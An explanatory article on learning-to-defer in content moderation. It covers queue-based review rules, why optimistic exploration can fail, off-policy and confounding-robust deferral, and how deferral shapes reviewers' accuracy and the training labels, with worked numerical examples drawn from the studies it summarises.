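| Threats in new slang | 200 | 5% | 80% | Keeps | 0 |

After retraining, the model scores teasing at about 10%, and the platform leaves those posts up without review. The slang still scores 5% because no moderator has seen any of it, so 160 threats a day stay up.

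The platform would eventually discover its mistake if it reviewed a random 1% of the posts it keeps. But if it keeps a million posts a day, it would have to review 10,000 a day, and only about two of those would be threats in the new slang.

### Training the model and the deferral policy together

Fixed thresholds also ignore how well moderators handle each kind of post. Learning to defer takes this into account. Let m(X) be the model's prediction, H the moderator's verdict and c the cost of a review, and let s(X) be 1 if the post goes to a moderator and 0 if not. Training chooses m and s together to minimise

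$$E\big[(1-s(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{m(X)\ne Y^*\}+s(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{H\ne Y^*\}+c)\big],$$

where **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a platform has 600 posts in English and 400 in Welsh, and a small model that can learn only one language well. The model errs on 5% of posts in that language and 40% in the other. Moderators err on 5% of English posts and 30% of Welsh ones. A model trained by itself would learn English, because that minimises its own errors. The platform would then send the Welsh posts to moderators, for a total of 150 errors. Training the model and the deferral policy together would produce a model that learns Welsh and a policy that sends the English posts to moderators, for a total of 50 errors.

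Calculating this objective directly requires both Y\* and H for every training post, but the platform records neither for posts it kept or removed automatically.

### Which posts should join the queue?

Lykouris and Weng study a platform that must learn from its own reviews while posts wait in a queue. At most one post arrives in each period. The platform sees the post's type k, such as text or video, but not its harm c, which is positive for harmful posts and negative for benign ones. A post of type k attracts views for $\ell_k$ periods, and its harm counts in every period it stays up. Removing a benign post also causes a loss because users miss worthwhile content.

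With enough labels, the platform can learn the average harm of each type, $h_k$. But only a reviewer can tell whether a particular post is harmful, and the model assumes that reviewers are always right. Without a review, the platform's best choice is to remove the post if $h_k$ is above zero and keep it otherwise. Its expected loss per period is then

$$r_k=\min\big(E[\max(c,0)],\;E[\max(-c,0)]\big),$$

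where the first term is the loss from keeping the post and the second is the loss from removing it. A review can save up to $r_k\ell_k$ over the post's lifetime.

Reviewing every post would overload the reviewers. If one post arrives each period and a review takes two periods on average, about 500 posts will be waiting after 1,000 periods. The next post will wait about 1,000 periods for its review, and people may have stopped viewing it by then.

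Lykouris and Weng's rule therefore compares the loss that a review could avoid with the delay it would add. A post joins the queue if

$$\beta\, r_k\,\ell_k \ge Q_k,$$

where $Q_k$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is $1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where K is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest lifetime. Reviewers choose the type with the largest queue, adjusted for how quickly they can review it, and take its oldest post.

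These are the numbers from one of the simulations, where c is 1 for a harmful post and −1 for a benign one, and β is about 0.007:

| | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a post is harmful | 50% | 95% |
| Lifetime in periods | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Best action without a review | Keep or remove | Remove |
| Expected loss without a review | 5,000 | 50 |
| Joins the queue if the number of that type waiting is at most | 35 | 0 |

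Fixed thresholds can't adapt in this way when posts surge or staff go home. In another simulation, the platform alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. The queue-based rule stayed close to the best achievable loss, while rules that ignored the queue did much worse.

### When optimistic exploration fails

The queue rule requires $r_k$, which a new platform doesn't know. A standard solution, called optimism, is to use the highest value of $r_k$ that is plausible given the labels so far. Posts of an unfamiliar type then appear worth reviewing, and the labels from those reviews correct the estimate.

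Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail. In the simulation with text and video, one text post arrives in each of the first 5,000 periods, but each review takes two periods on average, so a long queue of text posts builds up. From then on, 60% of new posts are text and 40% are video, and text posts alone still arrive faster than reviewers can handle them.

With no video labels, the optimistic estimate of r for videos is 1, the maximum, so videos join the queue until eight are waiting. But the platform lets at least 35 text posts wait, and reviewers choose the type with the longer queue. In the simulation, they never reviewed a video. The platform's estimate of average harm for videos stayed at zero, so it kept them all. By a rough calculation, about 38,000 videos arrived and 36,000 of them were harmful.

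The optimistic rule counts only what a review would save on the post being reviewed and ignores any savings on later posts. It therefore puts text first, since reviewing a text post saves 5,000 on average, while reviewing a video would save 1,000 on the most optimistic estimate. But keeping a video costs 950 on average and removing it costs 50, so learning that most videos are harmful would save 900 on each later video, or about 34 million in total.

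For a similar example, Lykouris and Weng prove that the chance of any video getting a review in T periods is at most 2/T. The same failure would occur with mostly benign videos if the platform removed videos, rather than keeping them, when the estimate is zero.

### One place for an informative post

The remedy is a second queue that holds only one post, which reviewers take before any other. A post enters if this queue is empty and the platform can't yet tell whether posts of that type are harmful on average. In the simulation, the range of plausible values for $h_k$ after n labels is

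$$\hat h_k \pm \sqrt{8\ln t / n},$$

where $\hat h_k$ is the average harm in those labels and t is the current period. The post qualifies only if the range extends below −γ and above γ. The margin γ prevents reviewers from spending too long on types whose average harm is so close to zero that a wrong guess costs little.

By this formula, about 85 labels would be enough to establish that videos are harmful. In the simulation, the new rule learned early that they were harmful and had a lower total loss than optimism alone. As the lifetime of videos increased, its advantage first grew, because each misclassified video did more harm. With still longer lifetimes, the advantage shrank towards zero, because optimism alone was enough to get videos reviewed.

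Lykouris and Weng compare the new rule with a benchmark that knows how harm is distributed within each type and reviews posts without delay, but has the same number of staff. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the effect of uneven staffing, the rule's average extra loss per period is at most of order

$$\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}+\frac{K\ell_{\max}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The second term is the loss from learning, and it shrinks over time. The first is the loss from queueing, and it would only double if all posts stayed relevant for four times as long, whereas the extra loss from reviewing everything or nothing can quadruple. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic rule can always avoid a loss that grows with the square root of the longest lifetime.

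Real platforms have far too many types to learn about each one separately. In a further version, labels for one type also provide information about types with similar features, and the guarantee no longer depends on the number of types.

This method would find the threats in new slang only if the platform's features distinguished them from ordinary conversation. If the threats were a small part of a large, mostly harmless type, the platform would be confident about the whole type and have no reason to look further. The learning guarantees also assume that each type's harm stays the same over time, and new slang can easily violate that assumption.

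### Language models with busy experts

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (October 2026) applies similar ideas to a language model that can pass questions to a human expert. The system may, for example, ask the model the same question several times and use the number of matching answers as a confidence level. The model itself doesn't change, but the system has to learn how often the model is right at each level $j$, a rate called $h_j$.

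If a wrong answer costs $c_e$ and b questions are already waiting, the best policy defers when

$$c_e(1-h_j) > M(b),$$

where M(b) is the cost of consulting the expert plus the extra delay that this causes for later questions. The system doesn't know $h_j$, so it uses the lowest value that is plausible given the expert's answers so far.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and deferral costs $3, so the system should defer whenever accuracy is below 70%. At one confidence level, the expert has checked 20 answers and found 18 correct. With 50,000 questions in total, the method's lower limit for accuracy is about 35%, so the system keeps deferring. After 180 correct answers out of 200, the limit is about 76%, and the system starts answering. If a long queue raised the cost of deferral to $7, the threshold would fall to 30%, and the system would answer after only 20 checks.

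Using the plain average instead could end learning too early. If the model is right 60% of the time at a given level, the first answer the expert checks has a 60% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the average is 100%, so the system stops deferring at that level and never gets another label there.

The method's total extra loss over T questions with K confidence levels grows in proportion to K log T if the model's accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the deferral threshold. In the worst case it grows roughly as √(KT), and no method can do much better. In a test with medical exam questions, ignoring the queue did no harm when experts finished each question before the next arrived, but it was harmful when they were slower. The study assumes that experts are always right.

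Earlier theoretical work leaves out the queue and studies classifiers that see a label immediately, but only when they abstain. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the guarantees in that work trade off wrong predictions against abstentions made to get labels. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, include the reverse case, in which a label appears only when the classifier makes a prediction, much as a lender sees repayment only on loans it makes. They prove that the rates of mistakes and needless abstentions can both shrink toward zero if the true labels follow a sufficiently simple rule. Their method can learn from its own wrong predictions, which a moderation model can't do.

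### Learning deferral from past decisions

Even years of moderation records show only what happened after the action each moderator chose, a limitation researchers call bandit feedback. If a moderator put a warning on a post, the platform can see whether users kept complaining, but not whether removing the post would have worked better.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, train an algorithm and a deferral policy from such records. Let $a_i$ be the action a person took in case i and $r_i$ the resulting benefit. If d(x) is the chance of sending a case to a person and C the cost of that person's time, training maximises

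$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[d(x_i)(r_i-C)+(1-d(x_i))\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the algorithm's chance of choosing the recorded action, and $\pi_0$ is the person's. The fraction is a form of inverse probability weighting.

Suppose moderators removed 20 of 100 similar posts and put warnings on the other 80. The removals worked 18 times and the warnings worked 56 times, so the moderators' success rate was 74%. An algorithm that always removed such posts would have an estimated success rate of 18/20, or 90%. The platform would therefore let the algorithm handle these posts.

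That estimate assumes moderators had no useful private information, which rules out one of the best reasons to defer to them. Without such information, the case for deferral depends more on the algorithm's limits. In an experiment with images, adding people raised the total reward from 66.5 to 79.2 when the algorithm was a very small neural network, and from 77.7 to 86.4 when it was somewhat larger.

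The team also tested the method on about 300 text-classification cases that crowd workers had judged. With no penalty for using human time, the algorithm alone was right about 77% of the time, a randomly chosen worker 83%, and a combination of the two that didn't choose between workers also 83%. Choosing which worker got each case raised accuracy to 90%, mostly by avoiding the weakest worker. When the penalty for using human time was high enough, the system sent every case to the algorithm.

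Overlap fails if moderators always take the same action on a certain kind of post. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, a longer version of their paper, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) propose treating such consistency as a sign of expertise, an idea they take from the hotline research.

### Allowing for what moderators know

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, allow for private information. They use a limit Γ like Mansouri's, but on decisions instead of outcomes. The odds that a person chose the recorded action, given everything the person knew, must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds estimated from recorded features.

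This example uses the same numbers as theirs. Of 100 posts that look alike in the records, 50 belong to harassment campaigns. Removing a campaign post is worth two points, keeping any other post is worth one, and the wrong action is worth nothing. Moderators can see the whole conversation and choose correctly 80% of the time.

The moderators remove 40 campaign posts and 10 others, and earn 120 points in total. An algorithm that removed all 100 posts would earn 100 points. But the 50 posts the moderators remove earn 80 points, or 1.6 each, so ordinary weighting predicts 160 points for the algorithm. A platform that trusted this estimate would replace its moderators with an algorithm that earns 20 fewer points.

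With Γ = 4, each removed post can stand for as few as 1.25 posts instead of two. The lowest estimate for removing everything is then 100 points, so the method sends these posts to moderators. Any Γ above 2 leads to the right choice in this example, but the platform can't determine Γ from its records.

### Do people decide differently when the model defers?

These methods usually assume that a deferral policy doesn't affect how well reviewers judge the cases they get. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a similar assumption with 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

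The clinicians handled the first three patients without AI. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. The other half saw only some of them, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician on the rest. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. The table shows the results for conditions where the prediction was wrong or was one of those few:

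| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the model from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions with visible predictions. Judges who override a risk score, by contrast, can see the score they disagree with.

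Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians, but it suggests that experience with the tools could help. The clinicians reviewed real cases in an online survey, so they may have taken less care than they would at a bedside. A hospital that withholds alerts at random to evaluate its model would probably see a smaller increase in missed treatments, because its doctors needn't know that an alert is missing.

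### Too many cases of one kind

A deferral policy also determines the mix of cases that reviewers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that three common methods tend to defer whichever class was rare in the training data. In one experiment with tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, making one of these classes scarce in the training data raised its share of the deferred tweets from about half to about 90%.

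They then tested how such a mix affects people by asking 226 online participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw an even mix, while others saw 90% of one kind. People did worse on the kind they saw most. They correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when the mix was even, 62% when most were smooth and 79% when few were. Overall accuracy was 75% with an even mix and about 65% with either uneven mix.

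This result is the opposite of a well-known problem in airport screening, where people miss rare dangerous objects. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In an exploratory analysis of the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run of the same answer were more often wrong. The participants got no feedback and no warning about the mix. Moderators with months of experience would know what to expect, so they might be more likely to miss rare cases, as airport screeners do.

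### How changed reviewers change the labels

When reviewers' judgments change, so do the training labels. Suppose a platform sends moderators 1,000 posts of one kind, of which 900 are harmful. If the moderators perform like the participants who saw mostly smooth galaxies, they correctly identify 62% of the harmful posts and 86% of the harmless ones. They label 572 posts as harmful (558 correctly and 14 wrongly), so the recorded harm rate is 57% instead of 90%.

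Trained on the moderators' labels, the next model scores these posts at about 57%, so the platform keeps sending them to moderators, who continue to see mostly harmful posts. With accurate labels, the model would score them above 80% and the platform would remove them automatically. The labels also distort the platform's evaluation of its model. A model that classified all 1,000 posts correctly would match the moderators' labels on only 644 of them and appear wrong more than a third of the time.

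If moderators reacted to deferral as the clinicians did, they would label 42 of every 100 harmful posts as harmless instead of 31. A model retrained on those labels could then score such posts low enough for the platform to keep them up without review, and no new labels would correct the mistake. Inverse probability weighting can't fix this, because it corrects for missing labels and these labels are wrong.

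Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix of harmful and harmless posts may be uneven, and designing deferral policies that account for its effect on accuracy. A platform could also add randomly chosen posts to the queue without telling moderators which ones. Most of these would be harmless, so they would make a mostly harmful queue more balanced. They would also provide labels for posts that the model would otherwise have kept without review.
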